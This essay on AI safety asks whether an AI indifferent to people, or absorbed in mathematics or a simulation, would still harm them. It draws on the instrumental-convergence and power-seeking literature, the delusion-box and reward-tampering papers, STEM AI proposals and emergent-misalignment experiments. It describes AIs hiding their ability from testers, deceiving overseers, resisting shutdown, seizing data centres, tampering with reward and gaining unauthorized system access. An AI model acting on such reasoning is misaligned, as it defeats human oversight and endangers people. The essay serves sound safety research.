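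Yudkowsky and Soares say that the most plausible story they know in which humans go on living involves selling such a record. The AI sends out probes to harvest the energy of distant stars and meets aliens defended by their own superintelligence. For some unstated reason, the aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and run digital copies of the humans in it, who can then debate whether it was technically true that "everyone died". The story requires that aliens exist, meet the AI and want the record, so it's better as an illustration of how little a collector's interest promises than as a forecast.

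### People an AI could not afford to ignore

An AI that found people completely uninteresting would still have to think about them for as long as they could help or stop it. Even an AI that wanted only to settle questions in number theory would need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people now provide. AI Impacts points out that if everyone on Earth suddenly died, the AI would probably be doomed too, because nobody would run the power plants that supply the grid.

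In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR describes what AI systems would need to do to keep running without people. She uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean a population of AI systems, together with its chips, robots and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. At first, Cotra writes, the systems would have to repair their own buildings and power stations. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put the chips.

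People can also switch an AI off or retrain it, and while they can, it has reason to know who might want to and why. They might also build another AI with different goals. A rival that wanted paperclips would compete with the number theory AI for every chip and power station, so the number theory AI would have reason to follow what other laboratories were doing. Finally, people have things to trade, including their labour and property. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how an AI that still needed human workers might pay individuals or companies to complete tasks.

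This attention need not be friendly. The same work warns that an AI bent on preserving itself might secretly influence world leaders or pretend to share human values. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a formal model of bargaining between people and AI, in which people would halt a very capable AI if they recognized it. If such AIs aren't too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their ability, including those that care about people. To fool the people testing it, an AI would have to study them carefully.

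### As an AI needs fewer people

Mohseni's model also shows how these reasons weaken. People get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI uses the rest for its own goal. When people get enough to keep their labour and institutions going, the AI's output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. When they get less, its output is θκ(1 − x), where θ is the AI's independence, which runs from 0 for an AI that can do nothing without people to 1 for an AI that does not need them.

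An AI that cares nothing for people could keep everything and produce θκ. It would do better by paying them only if

κ(1 − x) > θκ, which means x < 1 − θ.

The capability κ cancels out, so greater capability does not by itself change the largest share of the resources the AI would give up. That share falls as the AI becomes more independent, from almost three quarters at θ = 0.25 to less than a tenth at θ = 0.9 and nothing at θ = 1.

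Whether this is enough depends on what people need to be as well off as they were before AI. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need a tenth of them. Trade could then benefit both sides until θ reached 0.9, provided that a tenth was also enough to keep human institutions running. But an AI that bargained hard might leave people worse off long before that, because it would only need to give them enough to keep them working.

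People can also threaten the AI. If a conflict would make it lose a fraction γ of the output it could get with all the resources at full productivity, it would be willing to give up as much as a fraction 1 − θ + γ of that output. But the threat shrinks as the AI grows, because losing one data centre matters far less to an AI that has 30,000 than to one that has three.

The model divides up resources, not attention, but it suggests when an AI would have most reason to think about people. Information about them is most valuable when they could still change the outcome and the AI can't be sure what they will do. That could well be when the AI can almost manage alone but people can still stop it. Mohseni shows that people then have a reason to halt it, because they expect worse terms later and the AI can't credibly promise to keep the present ones. The AI would therefore have strong reason to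 persuade, reassure or deceive them.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that the AI industry now needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She would like researchers to work out the number properly and track it as it falls. The table lists rough stages and the people an AI would have reason to think about at each one.

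| People the AI still needs | What they could withhold or do | Whom the AI has reason to attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions | Work throughout the economy; shutting the AI down | Governments, whole industries and the public |
| A million down to 10,000 | Jobs that robots still do badly | Workers and owners at each bottleneck |
| A few thousand or fewer | A handful of essential tasks | Particular people, to win over, coerce or replace |
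| None | Sabotage; building a rival AI | Anyone still able to do either |

Lee doubts that the number will fall into the thousands any time soon. Robots may do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person for the rest, and if an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. But he thinks an AI could direct workers through earpieces and cameras a decade or more before robots could replace them. The AI would supply the expertise, so any willing worker would do.

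Such workers would have little power. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, competition leaves each group with only what it would have had without a deal. So an AI might stop attending to individual workers well before it stopped needing workers.

Cotra wrote in January that AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would do so within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent and the chance of it never happening at 10 or 20 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years. He thinks that robots with good hands and low repair costs are far off, and that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in the heads of its staff. Cotra expects companies to train AI to do that work because it would be profitable. If Lee is right, people will be of practical importance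 to AI for most of this century.

That importance would not necessarily keep people safe in the meantime. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for physical work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that a deal with a self-preserving AI would probably last only until the AI could take over. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models humans and AI as populations that affect each other's growth, finds that dependence can favour AI that benefits people. But people have to keep rewarding that kind of AI in particular, and a sufficiently independent AI population can keep growing while the human one declines.

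Horses went through something like this. A farmer in 1900 had to think about feeding, shoeing and resting his horses every day. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Many of the remaining horses belong to people who simply like them, and Musk hopes humans will be in roughly that position.

A self-sufficient AI might still watch for people who could sabotage it or build a rival. It might also take away their means of doing so. It would then have no practical reason to think about them. Mohseni accepts that an AI that doesn't need people could leave them alone if it doesn't want their resources.

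Even a small share of such an AI's attention could be a lot of thinking. Musk asked Patel to imagine a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence. If those machines spent one millionth of their thinking on people, that would be about as much thinking as all people now do.

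## Can an AI care only about mathematics or a simulated world?

An AI that neither cared about people nor needed them could still be harmless if it wanted nothing in the physical world. People who imagine a superintelligence absorbed in number theory, or in a simulated universe it created, often seem to have such an AI in mind. But an AI could "care only about mathematics" in several ways, and some of them would give it as much use for the physical world as a paperclip maximizer has.

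### Four things the AI might want

Suppose the imaginary AI that wants only to settle open questions in number theory is working on the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. It might want

- the conjecture to be true
- a proof to exist, in a computer's memory or on paper
- to answer with a correct proof, whatever happens in the world
- a simulated university to keep running, with simulated mathematicians at work on the conjecture

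An AI that wanted only the conjecture to be true would have no reason to do anything. Say it gives a value of 1 to a true conjecture and 0 to a false one, and thinks the conjecture 95 per cent likely. Then for every action a,

E(U | a) = 0.95

because nothing it does can add or remove twin primes. Building a thousand data centres scores 0.95, and so does switching itself off. Looking for a proof doesn't help, because the search might turn up a disproof instead, and before it begins the average over the possible results is still 0.95. This AI would have no motive to hurt anyone and no motive to avoid hurting them. Nobody would want to build it, because it would have no reason to do any mathematics.

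A slightly different AI might want to be sure that the conjecture was true. Its goal would then concern its own beliefs, which are stored in physical memory. It could reach that goal by finding a proof or by editing that memory to remove its doubts.

In one sense, every proof already exists, because a proof is a finite string of symbols that can be translated into a number, and that number has always existed. An AI that wants a proof to exist must therefore want a physical copy. This goal can guide its actions because the AI can make one.

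How many physical resources the AI needs depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants the proof to be found once, it can stop when that happens. If it wants the proof to last, it has to protect copies against fire, decay and people for as long as it can. Storing proofs takes little hardware, but finding them takes far more, and there are always more questions in number theory to answer. The AI safety researcher Peter Barnett notes that an AI that wanted only to run specific computations might act in the real world to get more computing power. He made this point in the online discussion of *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, a 2024 report he wrote with Jeremy Gillen.

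Quila, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, describes goals that could guide an AI's thinking without giving it this reason to act. Quila calls a system "platonic" if it has no goals, or if its goals concern only what to output "in isolation from any world". A system that wants to give a proof as its answer would qualify, but not one that wants to make sure the proof ends up in the memory of the computer doing the work.

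This distinction matters when the AI gets stuck. An AI that wants a proof in memory and can't find one has reason to look for more computers, but a platonic AI would gain nothing from them. A program's code and input determine its output as strictly as arithmetic determines that 17 is prime, so a new data centre elsewhere does not change what the original program would output. Being unplugged would not matter to the AI either, because its goal concerns what the program would output if it ran, and doesn't require that it run. Similarly, an ordinary chess program looks for the best move under the rules, and picks the same move whether or not somebody is about to unplug it.

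A platonic AI could still cause harm without intending to. A proof in number theory might contain a fast way to factor large numbers, which would expose much encrypted information. The distinction also blurs for AI agents, because many of their outputs are commands that buy things, run programs or send messages. Quila presents platonic goals as something to aim for and is still looking for a method that reliably produces them.

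The simulated university is partly a mathematical object. In the Game of Life, the rules and the starting pattern determine what the grid will look like after 1,000 steps, whether or not anybody runs it. An AI that cared only about what would happen in the university would have nothing to do, like the AI that wants the conjecture to be true. But if it wants those events to take place, it needs hardware to run the simulation.

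It would also need to keep that hardware running, because a power cut stops a simulation, though it doesn't erase a proof saved on a memory stick. If the AI wanted a million simulated years and didn't mind when they ran, it could save the state of the university and resume later. If it wanted the university never to stop, it would have to think about fuel, spare parts and anyone who could turn the hardware off, even if almost all its attention went to what the simulated mathematicians were doing.

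An AI that mistakenly thinks it is in a simulation can also affect the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests they understood to be simulations.

### The delusion box

An AI might not need to build a simulated world if it could change what it observed. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would alter their own observations. They imagined a delusion box between an agent and the world, and all the agent's observations pass through it. At each step, the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program that can alter those observations in any way. The program initially changes nothing.

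Ring and Orseau compared four idealized agents with unlimited computing power. The agents learn about the world in the same way and differ only in what they are trying to get.

| Agent | What it tries to get | What it would make the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The most reward, which arrives as part of its observations | The maximum reward, with the rest of the view unchanged |
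| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal, as soon as possible | The shortest series of observations that counts |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Something easy to predict, such as endless zeros |
| Knowledge-seeking | Evidence that rules out as many possible worlds as it can | Nothing, since it has no lasting use for the box |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to weigh the box against honest work. Let P be the probability it gives to having a working box, and let r be the average reward it would earn without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward if there is no box after all. The box is therefore the better choice once

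P > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work would earn half the maximum, the agent will turn to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box works.

The goal-seeking agent should use the box at a much lower P, because a result loses half its value with each step of delay. Suppose it counts its goal as reached when it sees a proof checker report success. If it can produce that sight in 3 steps with the box and in 10 steps with a real proof, the box is worth P/8 and the proof 1/1,024. The agent should then use the box as soon as P exceeds 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent.

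The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box because, as Orseau later told MIRI, an agent cannot fake knowledge. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents are interested only in "some inner value" and not in the world. Their agents are very different from any real machine, and they argue for most of these results without formally proving them.

The goal-seeking agent also falls for the box because Ring and Orseau define its goal only in terms of what it observes. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard recommends defining goals in terms of the agent's model of its environment. Such an agent would predict that setting the box to show a finished proof would produce only a picture of a proof, so it would have no reason to do it. Hibbard warns that the model has to be accurate, since a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot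 himself.

The number theory AI has this kind of goal, because it treats a question as settled only when a correct proof exists. It would not retreat into the box, and it would need real computers to find proofs.

Developers may not be able to choose which of these goals they get, because training works through signals. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an AI that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. A person watches and presses a reward button when they see one there. The trainers want the AI to earn the reward only by providing a real apricot, but a capable AI could also earn it by making a fake one, taking control of the button, changing what it receives when someone presses the button, or putting a screen in front of its own camera.

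Mathematics is easier to verify than apricots because a program can check a formal proof line by line, without relying on a camera or a person that a fake might fool. But the AI still receives its reward as a message from software on a physical computer, and a capable enough AI might learn to tamper with the software or the computer.

### Would an AI content with false observations be harmless?

An AI that had used the box might seem likely to leave people alone, since it could show itself a perfect score forever and stop paying attention to them.

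Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt this in the second half of their paper, where the world can read and rewrite the agent's code. In their main example, the only threat to the agent is being replaced by a "simpleton", a program that always sets the box to show a reward of 0. As long as the agent remains itself, it can set the box to show a reward of 1. It therefore gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so an agent that seeks reward has the same best plan as one that seeks only to survive. Because the agent has changed only the reward it sees and not its other observations, it can still watch for threats.

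The other two agents that use the box face a harder choice, because they must replace their whole view with a false one and so can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Those threats could include anyone able to switch it off.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain how an agent might come to care about its signals in the first place. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* sets out their main example:

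1. A magic box reports how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera shows the number to the agent, which receives that number as its reward.
2. All its past rewards fit two explanations. The reward might be the number on the box or the number that the camera sees.
3. A rational agent would want to know which is right, if it can find out cheaply. It puts a piece of paper with another number on it between the box and the camera.
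4. Its reward matches the paper. From then on, the agent tries to maximize the number that the camera sees.

The agent then has reason to make sure the camera sees a 1 for as long as possible. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an agent is rewarded when a camera detects a human smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, and it might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

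Cohen and colleagues think the agent would keep strengthening its defences. Suppose those defences leave a one-in-a-million chance each year that an asteroid or a saboteur will damage the camera, and thicker walls would halve that chance. The gain is tiny, but the agent has no other use for the energy, so it builds the walls, and then thicker ones. The Conversation article concludes that the agent would compete with people for every joule of usable energy on Earth. If it won, people would have no energy left for growing food.

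This argument applies only to agents that plan far ahead. An agent that cared only about its reward in the next minute would gain almost nothing from a fortress that took a year to build. A false world therefore makes an AI harmless only if the AI doesn't care how long that world lasts. Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches, including making agents short-sighted, or "myopic", and having AI imitate people, which gives it no reward to protect. They raise concerns about all five.

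The argument also assumes that the agent pursues reward, or whatever its reward might stand for. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether trained systems do this, and whether a comparison with evolution shows that they don't. Natural selection in effect rewarded our ancestors for having children, but most people don't try to have as many as they can. They want things that used to lead to children, such as sex and company. A system trained on proofs might likewise want something that went along with reward during training, and might leave its camera alone. That would give some protection against this danger, but it would also make the system's final goal harder to predict.

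### Training an AI on mathematics alone

Developers might try to give an AI an abstract goal by leaving it nothing else to think about. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal of this kind, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use tools that reveal some of the model's inner workings to check that it was not thinking about anything else. A model that knew almost nothing about human behaviour would be much worse at tricking people.

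*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons for avoiding AI that models humans. One is that people can more reliably check the work of an AI that doesn't. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and the planners like the design. If the AI knows a lot about people, it may have found a design that appeals to planners rather than one that works. If it knows only about transport, their approval is better evidence that the design is good.

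Kumar and Garrabrant also think that mistakes in building an AI would matter less if its goals were abstract. Suppose that developers accidentally give an AI a goal that it pursues without limit, and also get a plus or minus sign wrong. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then try to leave them unsolved, while one meant to give people what they want would try to bring about the opposite. Even an AI that pursues puzzles without limit might be very dangerous, but the worst outcomes Kumar and Garrabrant can think of depend on information about people.

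Training of this kind would direct an AI's attention by keeping it ignorant of everything outside its subject. An AI that had never heard of people could neither plot against them nor take care to avoid hurting them. Hubinger himself expects that the best possible STEM AI, taken to the limit, would have instrumental goals that put it at odds with humans. The hope is that the training would stop it from pursuing goals in that way at all. A model that thought only about its own subject might also design another model that thought about other things.

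The proposal also has practical drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even puzzles contain some information about their designers, and that it is not obvious how to use a machine that proves theorems to improve the future. Hubinger thinks a STEM AI could still be extremely valuable, for example by working out how proteins fold. But it could not help make other AIs safe for people, and the new technology it produced might make dangerous AI easier to build.

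### Would the goals stay as narrow as the training?

Gillen and Barnett doubt that an AI able to do difficult science would have goals confined to its subject. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, they consider projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Developers cannot list the steps of such a project in advance, so they can describe the task only by its result. The AI will meet unforeseen obstacles and must recognize which ways around them still lead to that result. They conclude that such an AI would behave as if it were pursuing outcomes in the world, and add that training on behaviour alone would not determine which outcomes.

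A commenter, Simon, objected that much of science is more like chess. If training rewards a program only for good chess moves, then thinking about anything outside the game wastes computing power, and training will tend to remove the habit. Simon argued that the same holds for mathematics that isn't about the real world or the AI itself. Caring about the future is an extra step, and an AI has no reason to take it unless the problem requires it.

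Barnett replied that an AI trained only on mathematics could still have objectives beyond it. If people discovered they were living in a simulation, they could easily form goals about the world outside, beginning with making sure nobody turned the simulation off. He suggested that chess programs don't form such goals because they are not smart enough.

Gillen conceded part of Simon's point. Developers can define a legal chess move or a valid formal proof without mentioning the future, so an AI could learn to produce either without caring about the world. They can't define a successful cancer treatment that way, because their only definition of success is a patient who is alive and well. Gillen allowed that an AI might instead aim at success in an imaginary world similar to ours, but saw no reason why training would favour that.

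On this view, formal mathematics is the best case for a purely abstract goal, but it is less clear how much of a long mathematical project stays formal. Gillen and Barnett's examples of large projects include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An AI that worked on something like that for months would have to deal with full disks, broken machines and a limited budget. Training it to get past such obstacles would reward it for keeping a project going in the physical world, and its goal might then become making sure that a proof exists. Developers could reduce this risk by having people or separate software manage the computers, although companies would have an incentive to give that work to the AI too.

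### What recent experiments can tell us

Training an AI on a narrow subject can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, on wrong answers to arithmetic word problems. They sorted the answers into five levels, from mostly correct to nonsensical, and none contained anything harmful. They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted how many of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests. The share was 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors and over 60 per cent after training on the worst. Wrong answers about trivia, cooking and sports gave a similar pattern.

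The trained model still tended to prefer the true answer in multiple-choice questions, even though it gave wrong answers when it answered freely. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the model becomes misaligned because it asserts what it does not believe. In a second experiment, they taught it single false facts about recent events in two ways. For 11 of the 12 facts, just telling the model to assert the falsehood misaligned it more than giving it a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any of these false datasets, so a developer can't be sure a training set is safe just because it contains nothing harmful.

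Some misaligned models also describe goals that reach well beyond their training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers asked models trained on trivia what goal the models would pursue if nobody controlled them. The answers included "World Domination", "To collect all data" and "Self-Preservation".

These results bear only indirectly on STEM AI. The models had already read an enormous amount of human writing, including stories about machines that take over the world, before they were trained on wrong arithmetic or trivia. The narrow training may have brought out a character they had learned from that writing. The narrow training also led to worrying answers because its content was false. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model on true versions of the facts, its rate of worrying answers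 did not rise. A direct test would train a capable model from scratch on correct mathematics alone, then give it a chance to act outside mathematics.

Removing people from a general model's training data would probably be much harder than removing a single subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from a model's training text by filtering out individual words and word fragments. The method worked better on larger models, and for the largest it was roughly equivalent to cutting the computing power spent on learning medicine by a factor of 7,000. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering can also durably remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But it suggests that this works because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, and notes that filtering out toxic text has not reliably made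 models safer.

Nearly everything people write contains knowledge about people. Even a library of formal proofs reflects which questions human mathematicians found interesting. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in virtual environments generated by a program, which would reveal much less about people. An AI that learned well enough to do original science might still work out how to influence people soon after meeting them.

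*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that would learn to explain the world, including why people say what they say, without wanting to change it. This does not depend on keeping the AI ignorant of people. The plan divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals, and tries to build the intelligence without the goals. The training would avoid rewarding goal-directed behaviour. Because people lie and make mistakes, the system would also learn to distinguish whether a statement is true from whether somebody said it.

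This comes close to what Quila hopes for, a machine that answers questions and does not care what happens next. But its users could still turn it into part of an agent. They would only have to ask it repeatedly which action would best serve their goal, and connect its answers to a program that carried them out.

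## Would an AI absorbed in abstract work leave the physical world alone?

Most ways of caring about mathematics would give an AI some use for computers. That is harmless in itself, as it is for a graduate student with a laptop. Whether the AI would disturb anyone depends on how much more it could achieve with more hardware and what it would risk to get that hardware.

### Means that suit almost any goal

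In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot whose only goal is to win at chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for people's safety. It would do this even without ambition or fear of death, because it can't win games while switched off and can win more of them with more computing power.

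Omohundro expected almost any sufficiently capable goal-seeking system to protect itself, improve itself, keep its present goals and gather resources. In 2012 Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Instrumental Convergence* from If Anyone Builds It, compare agents with different final goals to drivers who are headed to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

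Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that people might be fairly sure a superintelligence would get hold of resources even if they had no idea how. They compare this to a weak player facing a very strong chess program, who cannot predict its next move but can predict that it will win. The comparison is their reply to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do.

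The prediction is conditional, however. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains this with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary only if a certain end is to be achieved. In Aristotle's example, a saw must be made of iron to cut wood. An AI must have electricity to prove theorems, but how much it needs depends on which theorems it is trying to prove, how soon, and where it is.

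### A machine that wants one proof

The best-known example of instrumental convergence in an AI with a mathematical goal seems to come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently. In Bostrom's later version, the AI uses up the solar system. The entry on that version on the forum LessWrong, *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, attributes the idea only "possibly" to Minsky.

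The machine in this story is focused on the zeros of a function, and the Earth matters to it only as material. In If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the digital realm exists only through physical infrastructure, so even an AI that cared only about what happens inside computers would want matter and energy to build, power and cool more of them.

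They compare this with mining. People evolved on the surface, and evolution gave them no particular feelings about what lies a hundred metres down, but they dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal. Similarly, people don't eat silage, which is fermented grass, but they make a great deal of it to feed to cattle.

The comparison is convincing that an AI would use the physical world, but it is less informative about how much the AI would use. People dig where the copper is and leave most of the planet's crust alone, because digging is expensive and they have other things to do. Minsky's machine has nothing else to do, so only the resources that digging takes could limit how much it digs.

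### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument into a mathematical model. Its universe consists of separate regions, each of which can be in a limited number of states. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Some actions use resources up and others produce more. Nothing that happens in one region affects another except through the agent's pool of resources. At the end, the agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

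U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

It always chooses a plan that gives the highest possible total.

Suppose people live in one region, h. The agent is indifferent to h if Uₕ is the same whatever state h is in, so that cities, forests and bare rock all add the same number to the total. One might expect such an agent to ignore h and work elsewhere.

The result depends on whether h contains what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions that returns more resources than it uses. They have in mind projects like solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it with a surplus. Let u be the best total the agent can get outside h without taking any resources from h. If a cheap lunch in h would supply enough resources for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, then every one of the agent's best plans takes resources from h. A plan that leaves h alone scores at most u outside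 it. Taking the resources allows a higher score there, and the agent loses nothing in h because it values every state of h equally.

A little concern for people does not change this. The result still holds if the plan that uses h's resources scores more than u + Δ, where Δ is the difference between the agent's scores for the best and worst states of h. Suppose the number theory AI can settle 6 questions without the human region and 10 with it. If the worst outcome for people matters to it as much as 3 questions, then 10 is more than 6 + 3, and all its best plans still take something from them. If it matters as much as 5 questions, the theorem no longer applies, and the AI might leave the region alone.

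An AI could satisfy the theorem without ruining a region, for example by putting solar panels on one unused roof. The conclusion that it would ruin the region comes from an example Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of cells marked 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which marks it X forever and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

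Suppose the human region starts as 0110 and the region the agent cares about starts as 0000. The agent's best plan is to burn all four human cells and use the energy to turn the other region into 1111. The human region ends as XXXX, although the agent had nothing against it.

If the agent instead cared about the human region, and nothing else existed, it would use up one of the two 0s to change the other to a 1, leaving the row as X111. Anyone who lived there and liked 0110 would lose it whether or not the agent cared about the region. An AI that cares about a place will rearrange it to suit its own wishes, which may differ from those of the people who live there.

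The model leaves out a good deal. The agent foresees the results of all its actions, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit no real system could do. It stands outside the world it acts on, so nobody can damage it unless the modeller adds a special rule. Other agents appear only as a predictable part of the environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do allow that the agent would trade with people as long as trade brought in more resources than force would, but its attempts to take resources never fail by bad luck, as real attempts can.

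In the model in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", an agent takes any resource that yields more than the agent uses up in getting it, however small the gain. The paper concludes that anyone who thinks a superintelligence would leave people alone has to show that taking their resources would use up more than it yields. It finds this implausible, because a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. That figure doesn't show how much an AI would lose by sparing one planet among many.

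### A universe in two halves

The AI researcher Alex Turner describes a world where the argument fails. On his website, turntrout, he imagines that someone gives an AI its goal and the universe then splits into two halves that can never affect each other, with people in one half and the AI in the other. Whatever happens to people adds a fixed amount to the AI's expected score, which none of its actions can change, so even an AI with badly chosen goals would have no reason to kill people or gain power over them. Turner allows an exception for an AI that reasons in some unusual way, for instance by committing itself in advance to harming people's interests unless it gets what it wants from their half.

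His imaginary universe is almost the same as the region model without the shared pool of resources. Both have separate regions and an agent that may care nothing for people, but the agent can use the human region's energy for its goal only in the region model. So an AI's indifference is dangerous only when the things people depend on could also be useful to it.

People and any AI they build share a planet, unlike in Turner's universe, where the split puts people out of the AI's reach. The people who own the power stations can also switch the AI off, so it has a reason to care what they do even if it has all the energy it wants. An AI's goal could have a similar effect to the split if nothing in the physical world affected whether it was achieved, because people would then be useless to the AI. An example is an AI that cares only about which answer its program would give.

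### What is one more computer worth?

An AI that does want something from the physical world may still want only a little of it. Suppose that the AI wants one proof, and that its chance of finding it with computing power C is

P(C) = 1 − e^(−C/C₀)

Here C₀ measures how hard the problem is. With computing power C₀, the AI has a 63 per cent chance of success. Each further unit of computing power adds less to that chance than the one before.

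Suppose also that the AI can try to double its computing power, for example by seizing somebody else's data centres, and that if it fails, people will shut it down before it finds anything. It should try only if the risk of failure is below the level given in the table.

| Computing power now | Chance of a proof now | Added by doubling | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 63.2% | 23.3 percentage points | 27% |
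| 2C₀ | 86.5% | 11.7 points | 12% |
| 5C₀ | 99.3% | 0.67 points | about 1 in 150 |
| 10C₀ | 99.995% | 0.0045 points | about 1 in 22,000 |

Going from 5C₀ to 10C₀ raises an AI's probability of success by only 0.0067. It would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 to get there, but not 1 in 100. If doubling had no risk or other downside, the AI would always do it, going on to 20C₀ and 40C₀ for tiny gains. Minsky's machine consumes the Earth because doing so has no risk or other downside in the story.

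For a goal like this one, even a tiny penalty on computing power would stop the AI from using ever more of it, provided that developers can build the penalty into the AI's goals at all. Suppose the AI is penalized for each C₀ of computing power it uses. If the penalty is worth one-hundredth of a proof, the best amount to use is C₀ × ln(100), or about 4.6C₀. If it is worth only one-millionth of a proof, the best amount is about 13.8C₀. Making the penalty ten thousand times smaller only triples the computing power the AI uses.

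Two changes to the example weaken this reassurance. First, the AI may not know how hard the problem is. If it thinks the problem has a 10 per cent chance of being a thousand times harder than C₀ suggests, then going from 5C₀ to 5,000C₀ raises its chance of a proof by about 10 percentage points. Some conjectures might have no proof or disproof, and an AI that couldn't rule this out might search forever.

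People might also switch the AI off before it finishes. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of this, and the AI could remove the risk by taking control, with a 1 per cent chance of failing. It would then have reason to take control even if doing so gave it no more computing power. So an AI that needs very little hardware may still strongly want to keep what it has.

A goal that can never be completed gives quite different results. If an AI wants to settle as many questions as it can, can settle 100 with its present computers, and could settle 10 more with each doubling, it should accept a risk of up to 9 per cent for the next doubling and slightly more than 8 per cent for the one after that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want a great many strange things. On their view, even if most of those wants were easy to satisfy, a single open-ended one would give the AI a use for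 everything it could reach.

Impatience can also limit what an AI does. Imagine an AI for which a proof loses half its value with each month of delay. A proof that takes five months on its present computers is worth 1/32 as much as an immediate one. If the AI first spends two years building factories, the proof will be worth less than one ten-millionth as much. Impatience therefore rules out factories and other slow projects, such as covering a desert with solar panels. But it makes quick thefts more attractive, so the AI might well break into a data centre tonight for more computing power.

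Developers might instead build an AI that is easy to satisfy. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that an agent could "satisfice", accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. An AI content with a 99 per cent chance of a proof needs only 4.6C₀, so its goal gives it no reason to expand further. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that such an agent might also accept a plan to build a second, more ambitious AI and let that one find the proof.

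### Counting possible goals

These examples begin with a particular goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and several colleagues tried to generalize about goals. Their theorems concern an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each.

In a simplified case, an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or avoid this, which leaves three others open. If all four outcomes are scored at random, each is equally likely to score highest, so there is a three in four chance that the agent can reach the best outcome only by avoiding shutdown. If avoiding shutdown leaves 999 outcomes open, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Turner and his colleagues proved that in many environments with symmetries of this kind, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They define "power" roughly as how well an agent in a given position could achieve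 goals on average. Fourie also reads the theorems as being about preserving options.

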